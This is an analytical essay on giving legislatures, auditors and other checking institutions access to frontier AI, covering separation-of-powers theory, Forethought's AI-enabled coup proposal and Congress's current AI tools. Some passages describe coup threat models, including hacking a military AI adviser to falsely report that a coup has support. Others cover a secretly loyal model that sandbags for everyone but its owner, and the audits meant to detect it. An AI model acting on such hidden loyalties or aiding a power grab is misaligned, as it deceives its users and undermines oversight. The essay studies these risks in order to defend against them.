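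The fifth mechanism gives the president more control over the other four. The federal government has nearly three million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches and orders that checks every memo for agreement with his views, even on subjects he has never considered. Under the unitary executive theory, the president must control everything the executive branch does, and such a model would make that practical.

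Rozenshtein calls his argument forward-looking but not speculative, because the legal powers exist and the technology either exists or soon will. Much of what he says about the law is well supported, but the five mechanisms are still predictions about how presidents, officials and judges will behave. His nearest real example of the fifth is that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by Trump, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email, which is much less than controlling what those employees do.

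A checking institution with a frontier model could do more about some of these mechanisms than others. It could test a sample of automated enforcement decisions for errors. It could also compare officials' instructions to an agency's AI system with the law the agency was supposed to apply, if it could obtain those instructions. It could do little about a flood of propaganda, and the model would not help much if judges deferred whenever a president declared an emergency.

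Rozenshtein later joined two colleagues to set out a broader research agenda. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, start from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the other branches unless someone takes specific measures to prevent it. They give several reasons, three of which bear directly on what a checking institution would need:

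- Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order, because they have consciences or because a later government might prosecute them. An AI system built to obey would have no such reason to refuse.
- Congress and the public often learn of abuses from officials who leak them, as with the torture at Abu Ghraib. AI systems built to keep secrets won't leak, so officials may prefer to use them for the work most likely to cause a scandal.
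- A court can stop an action that is still under way. If a system finishes in seconds, a judge can only award a remedy afterwards, and that may be inadequate.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch and that governments are slow to adopt software. Their predictions about obedience and secrecy also depend on how people design the systems. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, for example, whether Congress could feasibly require the government's AI to refuse unlawful orders or to report certain events to a committee. If so, checking institutions might need less AI of their own. Otherwise, these institutions will have lost their human informants and will depend much more on what they can find in the records.

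The summer of 2026 provided a mild example of unequal access. Nonzero's *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab* points out that, while Trump was keeping Fable 5 off the market, his administration had Mythos and the public had neither. The president could in theory have used the strongest AI while denying it to "rival power centers". There is no evidence that he used it to gain power at home, as the article admits, and the government was not alone in having access, since the Glasswing partners still had Mythos Preview. But neither Congress nor the courts had any formal way to make sure that they had access too.

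### The criterion and its parts

Madison's requirements suggest that privileged access should go to institutions that already have the legal authority and the capacity to constrain the executive. This criterion explicitly mentions only authority and capacity, but a body that lacked independence or will would also be a poor check, so all four need some explanation.

Legal authority is a power under a constitution or statute to make the executive do something or suffer a consequence. Examples include the power to issue a subpoena, refuse money or cancel an unlawful decision. The power to publish a critical report is weaker, but still useful if other institutions act on the report. A think tank has no legal authority, even if ministers often take its advice.

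Capacity means the staff, expertise, information and time to use that authority. A body doesn't need to know as much as the agency it checks. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) makes this point about courts, which often can't tell whether a specialist agency reached the right answer but can still check whether it gave reasons and considered all the evidence. A court would need enough capacity to understand the record of an AI decision, and could leave rebuilding the system that made it to others.

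Independence means that the body being checked does not control the checker's appointment, removal, funding or orders. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of Enron, the energy company that paid millions of dollars to the auditor that approved its false accounts. Its rule is that whoever pays the checker owns the checker. That is a little too strong, since legislatures pay judges and still lose cases before them. The difference is that judges keep their jobs after such rulings, whereas Enron could have replaced its auditor.

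A committee that checks the executive also needs access to a model that the executive does not control. If it can use a frontier model only as long as the White House agrees, the White House has a new way to punish it. An official might cut off access the day before a hearing, as the government cut off Fable 5 in June, or read the committee's questions in the model's logs. The committee would then lack the independence it needed for that hearing, even if it were independent in every other respect. Madison wrote only about appointments and pay, but his reasoning also applies to model access.

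Will is a body's readiness to use its authority when doing so is unpleasant. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make it easier for Congress to oversee agencies, since members' personal staffs are small and can study only a few subjects in depth. But AI can't make members oversee an agency if they would rather blame it than take responsibility for it. Easier oversight may still have some effect on will, since a member who won't spend a year investigating an agency might spend a weekend on it. This only works where effort is the obstacle, because a better model won't make a member less afraid of the president.

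### What "already" excludes

A frontier model can add to a body's capacity by reading documents quickly, explaining technical terms and suggesting questions for a witness. It can't create authority, which only a constitution or a legislature can do, or make a ministry hand over a file. So a criterion that requires a body to already have full capacity excludes those that would gain the most from access.

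Suppose a ministry sends a checking body 60,000 pages of contracts, and each member of the body's staff can read 200 pages a day. A body with three staff needs 100 working days to read them all, and a body with 60 staff needs five. If both use a model that picks out the tenth of the pages that people most need to read, the small body finishes in ten days and the large one in half a day. The model saves the large body four and a half days and the small body 90, which could easily be the difference between the small body reporting before the ministry has spent the money and reporting after.

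These figures assume that the model picks the right pages. A careful body would have to check a sample of the other pages, which would be harder for a body of three. This difficulty is the main argument for requiring capacity before granting access. A committee that can't recognise the model's mistakes may accuse a minister of something he didn't do, and people would then doubt its next report. It may also be unable to protect the model from theft.

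The criterion therefore has two readings. On the strict reading, a body needs both authority and capacity before it gets access. On the relaxed reading, it still needs authority before it gets access but can build some of the capacity afterwards, with the model's help and within a set time.

A parliamentary committee might have the power to demand a ministry's records and cut its budget, but only three staff and no engineers. It would not get access under the strict reading, but it could under the relaxed reading if it met some conditions. For example, it might have to hire someone who understands the model, run the model on another public body's secure system, and show after a year that it had used the model in real inquiries.

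A proposed German AI security institute would have the opposite problem. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, describes proposals that would give it a narrow scientific mandate and organisational independence without making it a regulatory authority. It could probably run a frontier model better than the committee could, but it would fail on both readings because it couldn't demand a ministry's records or act on what it found in them. It might well deserve access under the criterion of testing competence, but only to examine the model, not the government.

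The relaxed reading is better, as long as it separates two kinds of capacity. The model provides the capacity to analyse records, so it makes little sense to demand all of it in advance. The capacity to keep the model secure and notice its errors has to come from elsewhere, and a body should have or borrow it before getting access. In this example, the committee could borrow it from the institute, whose staff would run the model and explain its weaknesses while the committee decided what to investigate. The staff would have to answer to the committee during that work, since an institute tied closely to the security services might be reluctant to scrutinise the services.

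Both readings leave open how the body's access should compare with the executive's. A committee could meet every condition and still have only an old model months after the ministry got a new one. Parity of access, the proposal that checking institutions should get the same model at the same time as the executive, addresses this problem.

### If members are loyal to their party

Madison expected officials' ambition to do much to keep the branches in check. A senator would defend the Senate because his own importance depended on it. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged this assumption in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, June 2006). In a lecture the following year, Pildes explained the article's thesis that the main competition in American government is between the parties rather than the branches, according to The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government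 Reenvisioned*.

A senator from the president's party usually gains more by protecting the president than by protecting the Senate. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) makes this point about members of Congress who invoke constitutional principles only when the other party holds the White House. The problem gets worse as the parties move apart, and Pildes (2010), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, judged them already further apart than at any time since the late nineteenth century.

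If Levinson and Pildes are right, Congress's will to check the president depends on the last election. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so committees will probably be eager to investigate the Republican administration in 2027. If Republicans had won, the committees would have had the same subpoena power but much less interest in using it. A developer that made the will to check the president its criterion for access would have to grant or withdraw Congress's access as election results changed.

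This is a good reason not to make a body's present will to check the executive a condition of access. It is also a reason to let the opposition use the model. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the federal parliament can demand a committee of inquiry, so the government's majority can't vote one down. Access could work the same way. If a committee's minority members could put their own questions to the model about records the committee already held, a loyal majority could no longer end an inquiry by declining to read the file. The model wouldn't help if the majority refused to demand the records in the first place.

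Giving the opposition access to the model would make it easier to steal or misuse, because more people would have it. Members would also be tempted to use it to win elections. Cowen lists planning campaigns among the things advanced AI might do, and he asks whether sitting members would gain an advantage over their challengers. A parliament could reduce the problem by limiting the model to official inquiries and having non-partisan staff keep the logs.

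### Guarantor institutions

Another reply is to give the model to institutions whose members aren't aligned with a party. In *The New Separation of Powers* (2000), Ackerman argued for looking beyond the American three-branch design and wanted a separate "integrity branch" to watch for corruption. Mark Tushnet argues in *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) that parties have weakened the old rivalry between the branches, and that constitutions now need separate institutions to protect democracy, such as electoral commissions and anti-corruption agencies. Tarunabh Khaitan calls these guarantor institutions. Each guards a particular constitutional requirement, such as fair elections or honest public accounts, that politicians have reasons to break.

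South Africa shows how such an institution can succeed where a parliament fails. Its constitution provides for a public protector, who investigates misconduct by officials. In 2014 the public protector found that President Jacob Zuma had benefited improperly from public spending on his private home and told him to repay part of the money. The National Assembly, where his party had a majority, cleared him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the public protector's decision was binding unless a court set it aside and that both the president and the Assembly had breached the constitution.

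The public protector had authority and independence, and used them when the legislature wouldn't act. But she also needed a court to make the president comply. This suggests that a developer who wants to restrain the executive should consider groups of institutions when deciding who gets access. If a guarantor such as the public protector uses a frontier model to produce evidence that the court can't follow, the court may not act on it.

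Pennsylvania tried something similar much earlier, with less success. Its council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the other branches had broken the state constitution. In *The Federalist 48*, Madison used its findings as evidence that the legislature had repeatedly broken the constitution. But in *The Federalist 50* he reported that the council had split into two hostile parties, that some of its leading members had been active in the state's politics, and that its decisions seemed to have changed nothing. A guarantor staffed by party politicians is likely to divide along party lines, as a legislature does.

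The literature on guarantors supports judging a body's independence by how its members get and lose their jobs, rather than by its name. The United States Constitution doesn't create a fourth branch. Some of the country's nearest equivalents belong to the legislature, and others sit inside the executive they watch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how bodies inside the executive can stay independent when the Supreme Court is increasingly sympathetic to full presidential control of that branch.

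### If politics does the constraining

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule raise a more radical objection in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world. Vermeule gave part of the reasoning in Balkinization (2011). A president's powers now go far beyond the constitutional text of 1789, mainly because the conditions that policy has to deal with change faster and faster, and legislatures and courts can't keep up. In their view, elections and public opinion hold presidents back, and legal checks do very little.

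AI could easily strengthen the first half of this argument, since it further speeds up the changes that policy has to deal with. The second half would undermine the criterion, because if legal authority hardly restrains presidents, there is little reason to choose institutions for having it.

The 2008 financial crisis supports Posner and Vermeule less than it may seem to, because even in an emergency the president's officials thought they needed a law and waited for one. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012), a review of their book, opens in the White House on 25 September 2008, in the middle of the crisis. The administration wanted hundreds of billions of dollars to rescue the banks and needed a statute to get it. Four days later the House of Representatives voted the bill down, and the administration had to return with a revised one. This was not much of a victory for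 Congress, since the administration got most of what it wanted within a week.

More recently, in Anthropic's court cases against the government, judges have blocked one designation and upheld another. These rulings are more consistent with legal checks being uneven than with their having no effect.

Even if Posner and Vermeule were right, there would still be a case for giving checking institutions frontier models, because voters can punish a president only for what they know about, and they learn much of it from audits, hearings and court cases. On this view, a developer should prefer institutions that publish what they find. An audit office that can only issue reports should then rank higher than its weak legal powers suggest, and a committee that works entirely in secret should rank lower.

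Rozenshtein's third prediction is also a problem for Posner and Vermeule, who rely on public opinion to restrain the president. If a president could use AI to flood the public with personalised messages, public opinion would become a weaker restraint, and legal restraints would matter more.

### Speed and secrecy

The oldest objection is in *The Federalist 70* (1788), part of the same series of essays as Madison's arguments. Hamilton argues there that good government needs an energetic executive, and that one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group. A defender of the White House could use this to argue against giving models to Congress, on the grounds that an agency may become slow and timid if it expects auditors to pick over every automated decision, and that hundreds of legislators can't be trusted with a model that breaks into computers. Cowen likewise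 worried about what some members might pass on to foreign powers.

Hamilton opposed splitting the executive between several people, and he opposed a council whose consent the president would need before acting. His reasoning counts against requiring an audit office, for example, to approve each use of AI by the defence ministry, but not against letting the office examine those uses afterwards. He thought legislatures should be slow, because disagreement there often improves a decision and restrains the majority.

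He also defended the single executive partly because one person is easier to watch. Members of a council blame each other for shared decisions, so the public can't tell who was responsible, and misconduct is harder to find and punish than when one person decides. This part of his argument supports giving access to institutions that check the executive. An official who once might have blamed the council could now say that an AI system recommended the decision. To test that excuse, someone outside the executive has to be able to examine the official's requests and the system's output.

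Secrecy is a real problem, but access can be narrower than the objection assumes. A committee that wants to read contracts doesn't need a model that will write exploits, and developers already sell versions that refuse to. Access can also be limited to the committee's cleared staff, on a secure system, rather than given to every member. The remaining risk is that the committee's questions would reveal secrets, which may justify a very small group of users for intelligence matters.

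Speed is harder to deal with. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables part of a foreign country's air defences within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders from the news. Congress could not have intervened even with the same model. The model could help Congress reconstruct the events afterwards, if the system kept records and the executive handed them over.

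For actions this fast, a limit has to be set beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of stock exchanges, which automatically stop trading when prices move beyond a level that people chose in advance. A legislature could similarly forbid automated attacks above a certain scale unless a named person approves them. It might use a frontier model to run the system through thousands of simulated attacks and work out where the limit should be. This slower kind of check suits what legislatures are good at.

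### What companies owe to a constitution

Separation of powers is a doctrine about organs of state. Drafters of a constitution use it to divide power between a president and a congress, and a judge may use it to decide whether one of them has exceeded its powers. It doesn't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to supply either branch with AI, so a committee that is refused a frontier model can't sue the developer for violating it.

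Some writers would extend the doctrine. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and business, and want checks and balances between all four. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) objects that private firms are making decisions of "genuine constitutional consequence" behind closed doors. That description fits a company choosing which parts of a government get its best model, but a constitution does not impose a duty on the company just because its choice has constitutional consequences. A legislature that wants such a duty would have to pass a law, though it could also get access by buying the model.

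The doctrine can guide a developer's choice but does not bind it. It gives the developer a reason to offer a model to a legislature or an audit office when it offers one to a defence ministry, and to consider the checking body's powers and independence as well as its computer security. The developer should use this freedom carefully, because committees also investigate AI companies, and a company that could choose which committee got its best model might choose the friendliest. A published rule giving access to every body with a given legal power would make that much harder.

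The doctrine applies more directly when the executive chooses who gets access. Madison wrote that no branch should have an "overruling influence" over another, directly or indirectly. If officials used their say under the June order to keep a new model from a committee investigating them, the executive would be interfering with a body that checks it.

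## The Forethought proposal: give independent bodies the same access as the head of state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes that when an AI capability is too dangerous to publish, several independent bodies should generally be able to use it on the same terms as the head of state. Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, published the report a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Most of it describes how someone might use AI to seize a country. Separation-of-powers theory selects institutions by what they can lawfully do to the executive, whereas Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar started from a worry about exclusive access to a decisive AI capability.

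### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out new policies, and enough people have to keep turning up for work, and any of them can refuse. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He thinks a regime with sufficiently powerful AI might instead replace the people who wouldn't cooperate.

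The threat begins when AI becomes better than the best human experts at skills that help in a struggle for power: designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer might also be able to run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate depends on AI using computation as efficiently as the human brain does, which is far from certain.

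Next, fewer people can use the best systems. Training costs rise until only a few developers can afford them, and a government may merge those developers into one project for security reasons. Inside a project, most employees lose access as the models become more dangerous and AI takes over their research. The chief executive can still demand an unrestricted version because it saves time, and the head of state can demand one on grounds of national security.

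This small group can then attempt things that used to take thousands of willing people. It could have AI design and build drones in secret, with no human workers to notice. It could hack the army's autonomous weapons, if these had replaced enough soldiers. Or it could use the model as a political adviser to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and remove the checks on its power one at a time, with an innocent explanation for each.

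Access to AI matters most in determining whether others can stop a coup. Davidson describes an executive coup as a long contest between an elected leader, who fills the courts and legislature with loyalists, and the institutions that resist. Venezuela is his best example. A leader who has powerful AI and can deny similar AI to those institutions has an advantage throughout the contest.

A military coup may need little force. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they often seize radio stations. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for advice and make it tell every user that the coup has broad support. Davidson told AXRP that secret control of 10% of an automated army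 could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and history supports only part of them. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but Davidson accepts that coups are very rare in robust democracies, where he thinks a gradual coup by the executive is more likely. The argument also depends on further progress in AI. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving she would worry only about moderate concentrations of power, of a kind we have seen before. Still, if a legislature waits for the dangerous capabilities to arrive, the people who control them may no longer want to share them.

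### The rule and its fallbacks

The rule applies in full to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. Forethought wants developers to make these capabilities public wherever possible. Developers should share any they don't make public with several independent "trusted actors", giving them the same access as the head of state and the developer's own executives. If the trusted actors can't use a capability, they should at least be able to read saved logs and transcripts to monitor those who do.

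Suppose a model can plan political campaigns better than any human consultant. Normally the developer would release it, and every party could use it. If the model were so persuasive that a general release would cause chaos, the developer would give the trusted actors access on the same terms as the president. If the government insisted on keeping the model inside the president's office, the trusted actors could still read the office's prompts and the model's outputs.

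Forethought's suggestions for trusted actors are:

- the developer's board;
- a large number of its employees;
- auditors, regulators and evaluators;
- parts of government, including the executive and the legislature, with people from more than one party;
- officials from trusted foreign governments and international organisations;
- journalists, civil society groups and academics.

This list doesn't include courts, although Forethought would have them help oversee any project that centralised a country's AI development. According to a summary by her interviewer, Qureshi, Hadshar now wants the judiciary to have frontier AI, along with the executive, the legislature and investigative journalists.

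This is a strong form of parity of access because it compares the trusted actors with the company's leaders as well as the president. If a chief executive were using an unreleased model that no government had, Forethought's rule would entitle a legislature to the model, while parity with the president alone would not. The rule doesn't mention timing, but timing is part of the reasoning behind it, since Forethought expects that a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in capability once AI progress accelerates. The 30 days that the US executive may get under the June 2026 order are much shorter, but they would still conflict with the rule if the president's staff used the model for their own work during that time.

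Reading logs is usually a poor substitute for using the model, because the reader can't ask it questions. But a committee that uses the same model as the president can find out what the model might have advised, and still needs the logs to find out what the president asked. Forethought therefore wants several parties to monitor the use of dangerous capabilities even when developers share them.

The committee may have far too much to read, though. If the president's office ran 10,000 copies of a model and each wrote 50 pages an hour, they would produce 12 million pages a day, and the committee would need a model of its own to search them. Forethought also warns that one session may not reveal misuse, because some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying. Reviewers would have to compare many sessions and know each user's job. They would also need a way to verify that nobody in the president's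 office was using a copy that kept no logs.

### Weapons and hacking

Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous capabilities with fewer people and having others monitor those people. Journalists, for example, would not get an AI that designs weapons. Giving such a system to only one person would make a coup easier, while giving it to everyone would also arm terrorists and hostile states.

| Capability | Who may use it | What restrains the users |
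|---|---|---|
| Weapons research and autonomous weapons | A limited group under government supervision | Oversight by the legislature and the executive; no one person commands enough weapons for a coup |
| Hacking | First, those who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military; later, more defenders | Close monitoring by several parties |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and evaluators | Logs and reviews, with more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power |
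| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible, otherwise the trusted actors | The number of independent users, and logs where few have access |

Forethought's proposal for hacking is close to the approach Anthropic later took with Project Glasswing, but it is more suspicious of the defenders, since someone who finds a flaw could keep quiet and exploit it. Forethought suggests that several people supervise the search together, or that an AI system monitors whoever finds a flaw until there is a patch. It would also keep the developer's executives out of the first group of defenders, because they are well placed to tamper with the next model.

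Forethought also wants early protection for the organisations that oversee AI developers. A legislative committee that investigates Anthropic or OpenAI would have a good claim to it, even if few people depended on the committee's software. The committee would probably have to wait if defensive value were the only criterion.

However, Forethought would share weapons and hacking capabilities least, and these would help most directly in a violent coup. A legislature that can't use a weapons model has to rely on its power to demand records and withhold funding. For these capabilities, the proposal depends at least as much on institutions with legal authority as on a large number of users.

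### An audit office or a newspaper

Forethought's rule depends on how many institutions have access and how independent they are, rather than on their authority and capacity. A newspaper, for example, has no legal authority but may be more independent than any public body.

Singh argues that soldiers and officials go along with a coup because they believe everyone else is doing so. If that is right, a newspaper could seriously obstruct a coup by showing that most of the generals had not agreed to it. The newspaper could do this without a subpoena, which is useless against a president who has stopped obeying the courts.

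Suppose a developer has an unreleased strategy model. The president, the developer's executives and a parliamentary committee already use it, and the developer is willing to give one more institution access. The candidates are the state audit office and an investigative newspaper. The audit office can demand any ministry's records, has 200 trained staff and reports to parliament. The newspaper has 30 reporters, no legal powers and a foreign owner. Both can keep the model secure.

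The audit office clearly has the stronger claim on authority and capacity. Forethought doesn't discuss such a case, but its reasoning favours the newspaper. Parliament already has the model through its committee, and a president who controlled parliament might be able to silence both the committee and the auditors, but would find the newspaper harder to silence.

Whether the auditors or the reporters are the better choice depends on what the president does next. If he overpays a friend's company and hides the money among thousands of payments, the auditors can obtain the records and search them with the model. The reporters can do this only if someone leaks the records. If he instead prepares to cancel an election and parliament tells the auditors not to investigate, the reporters can ask the model how a president would cancel an election, compare the answer with what he has already done,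 and publish the result.

If only one institution can have access, it should be the audit office, because governments waste money far more often than they cancel elections. The newspaper should come next, ahead of a second body that answers to the same parliament.

### Leaks and collusion

Each new holder adds to the risk of theft, as with Glasswing's partners. To take an invented example, suppose each outside holder has a 2% chance of leaking the model in a given year and a 50% chance of giving in to a president who attempts a coup, independently of the other holders.

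| Outside holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that they all give in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |

The first few holders provide most of the protection, but each additional holder adds to the risk of a leak. This favours a short list, at least for dangerous models. Forethought replies that most capabilities are safe to publish, and that even powerful strategic advice would probably not cause a catastrophe if many people had it. The main exception would be extreme powers of persuasion. Developers can also keep the model on their own machines and let others use it through a monitored connection, as Forethought suggests for versions without safeguards. This makes theft harder, but it lets the developer cut off any holder at any time, perhaps at the president's request.

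The calculation fails if the holders aren't independent. If all five would give in to the same threat, the chance that nobody resists is still 50%, but the developer has accepted five times as many opportunities for a leak. Some of Forethought's trusted actors would be easy to pressure, since a chief executive can dismiss employees and a president may appoint the regulators.

Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why people might not resist a permanent loss of power, even though it would harm them. AI could make everyone who owns capital so rich that possible opponents accept the money. They might be preoccupied with a war or mass unemployment. They might also mistake the loss of power for the usual amount of corruption.

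Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to limits now, while none of them knows who might later be able to seize power. It also expects that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect barriers would prevent many attempts. That seems right for opportunists, but a determined president would try to remove the barriers first. Giving access to the opposition and foreign governments would make this harder, because the president would have difficulty offering all of them something they want. But the White House has already asked developers to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute, and it is unlikely to welcome giving foreign governments permanent access.

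### Unequal computing power

A president and a parliamentary committee may have the same model but very different amounts of computing power. If the president can run a million copies and the committee only a hundred, the president has 10,000 times as many AI workers. Hadshar expects the rich to benefit most from AI because, with enough money and computing power, they can create more workers almost at once.

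In AI research, Forethought doesn't want any team to have much greater capabilities than the others, whether through better models or more computing power. For strategy, it says that rules against misuse remain important if everyone has the model but only a few can run it at full strength. According to Qureshi, Hadshar would also like computing power to be spread more widely.

The gap in computing power may matter less in politics than in weapons research. Forethought suspects that extra workers add less to political strategy than to technology. A campaign with a thousand strategists isn't a thousand times better than a campaign with one. A committee may therefore need only enough computing power to keep up with the president's main plans. Any grant of access should include a computing budget. Otherwise the committee could have the same model as the president but hardly be able to use it.

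### A model that secretly serves someone else

The arrangement could fail if the model were secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive might train it to do its best work for him and deliberately perform worse for everyone else. Ten institutions would then appear to have the same access, but only he could use the model's full abilities. A legislature that trusted such a model would be worse off than one without AI, because the model could mislead it when it suited him best.

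By April 2025, researchers had trained models that hid their goals, but Forethought considered the deception basic and easy to discover. It expected both deception and detection to improve. The main defence it recommends is an alignment audit, in which independent investigators look for hidden objectives using the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. It also recommends giving separate teams control of different stages of development, and taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the model since training, but not whether the model already had a hidden loyalty. Auditors could also miss such a loyalty, especially if the developer had much better AI than they did.

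An institution can partly protect itself by using models from two rival developers and comparing their answers. Both models could still make the same mistake, but a chief executive would find it much harder to corrupt a competitor's model as well as his own. Forethought wants armies to use several suppliers for a similar reason.

Hadshar supports these audits but, as Qureshi reports, warns that measures against one kind of power grab can make another more likely. For instance, an audit that cleared a model of loyalty to the company might encourage the military to deploy it under the president's sole command. Giving the model to several independent bodies is less likely to have this effect, because it doesn't help one contender at the expense of the others.

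### The argument after Mythos

Forethought's report was about AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra have since made the part about hacking more plausible. A small group with such a model might disrupt a power grid or a ministry's communications with fewer skilled accomplices than before. If a coup's success depends on who people believe is winning, a brief disruption at the right moment could substantially affect the outcome.

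The rest of the threat has not advanced as far. Plotters could seize an army by hacking it only if the army had replaced many of its soldiers with machines. A model's skill at finding software flaws is also poor evidence that it could outmanoeuvre a parliament.

Glasswing probably reduced the risk of a coup a little by giving defenders the model first, since plotters would need to exploit some of the flaws the partners were fixing. But Anthropic alone controlled the partners' access, which would give anyone planning a coup a good reason to pressure or infiltrate the company. Admitting more partners doesn't solve this if Anthropic can still cut them all off.

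Exclusive access to hacking skills may not last long. Once many rivals have models like Mythos, no single group will have the advantage, but many more groups could attack. The best protection will be to have already patched the flaws. A legislature can't protect itself from better political strategy in the same way. If a president has a much better strategic adviser, the legislature's main defence is to get one as good, but Glasswing offered its partners a model only for security work.

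## Congress and the Government Accountability Office

Congress can deny a president funding, rewrite the laws that every department works under and remove the president from office. It has far fewer staff than the executive branch, and they use ordinary AI tools. Congress is therefore a good test of the relaxed criterion, under which a body with legal authority gets a frontier model and builds some of its capacity afterwards.

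### Powers over the executive

The Constitution lets the Treasury spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law. Congress can therefore refuse to pay for a department's AI system, or pay on the condition that the department keeps complete records. It can also pass laws on how agencies use AI, although overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. The House can impeach an official by a simple majority, and the Senate can convict by a two-thirds vote.

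The GAO does much of the detailed work behind these powers. In November 2026 it had a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge' as Democrats question his independence*. That month the GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit, which turned out to be unsuitable for the detention centre the department wanted.

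Section 716 of Title 31 of the US Code gives the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, a right to agencies' records. If an agency withholds a record, the comptroller general can send its head a written request, which the agency has 20 days to answer. If the agency still refuses, the comptroller general can report this to Congress and the president, wait another 20 days, and sue. But the GAO can't sue over records of foreign intelligence work. The president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget can also block a suit over some internal or law-enforcement records by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's operations.

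Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the GAO can also sue when the executive withholds money Congress has appropriated. The GAO has found 12 violations of the act by the Trump administration's budget office, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration Violated Spending Laws* (2026).

But the GAO can't order an agency to stop what it is doing, and Congress probably can't give it that power. In 1985, Congress passed a law that let the comptroller general decide which automatic spending cuts the president had to make. The Supreme Court struck this part down a year later in *Bowsher v. Synar*. It reasoned that Congress can remove the comptroller general, so Congress would in effect control how the executive carries out the law. So Congress could let the GAO read every log of an agency's AI system,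 but not let it order the agency to switch the system off.

### The AI that Congress has now

The House approved its first AI tool for staff in June 2023 and gave out 200 licences in return for reports on how people used them, according to the Committee on House Administration. The committee warned at the end of 2024 that Congress's technology had historically lagged behind the executive branch's. It expected the lag to make effective oversight increasingly difficult without concerted action.

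In 2025 the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot. By August 2026, staff were using about half of them, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House rules forbid staff from giving chatbots constituents' information, making deepfakes, or leaving personnel decisions or final bill text to AI. Nobody the newspaper asked could name anyone disciplined under either chamber's AI rules. Copilot also refuses to criticise politicians, which could be awkward for staff preparing an inquiry into a cabinet secretary.

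The Senate is stricter. In March 2026 it approved Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT for work with official Senate data. They were the first tools approved under an unpublished framework that the Senate adopted in October 2025, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. But in September, NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reported that staff still couldn't use agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The sergeant at arms, who oversees the Senate's cybersecurity, does not let AI platforms open Senate drives, shared folders or email independently. A committee with 60,000 pages of contracts on its drive would have to upload them to a chatbot in batches.

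An agent with access to the Senate's files could leak them, which is a good reason for caution. But Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a nonpartisan think tank, told NPR that security isn't the best explanation for the delay. The sergeant at arms will be blamed if a tool causes a leak, and so has an incentive to slow approval. Schuman thinks Senate leaders could speed it up by asking.

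Price has not been much of an obstacle to access. In August 2025, the federal purchasing agency announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to participating agencies in all three branches for $1 each for up to a year (GSA, 2025). *Anthropic offers Claude chatbot to US lawmakers for $1*, from OODA Loop, reports that OpenAI's earlier $1 offer was for the executive branch. The Next Web reports that the House has since approved Claude but the Senate bars it for official use. It is unclear whether the Senate did this because the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If so, an executive-branch decision about a supplier also limited which AI tools the legislature could use.

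About 90% of Congress's AI spending now goes to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A committee investigating OpenAI may therefore have to use OpenAI's product to do it.

The Library of Congress wants an AI system under Congress's control. In March 2026 it asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to help the Congressional Research Service, its in-house think tank for lawmakers, analyse legislative data (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026)). The sum is small for a body that serves the whole of Congress, and it would pay for a platform rather than early access to AI.

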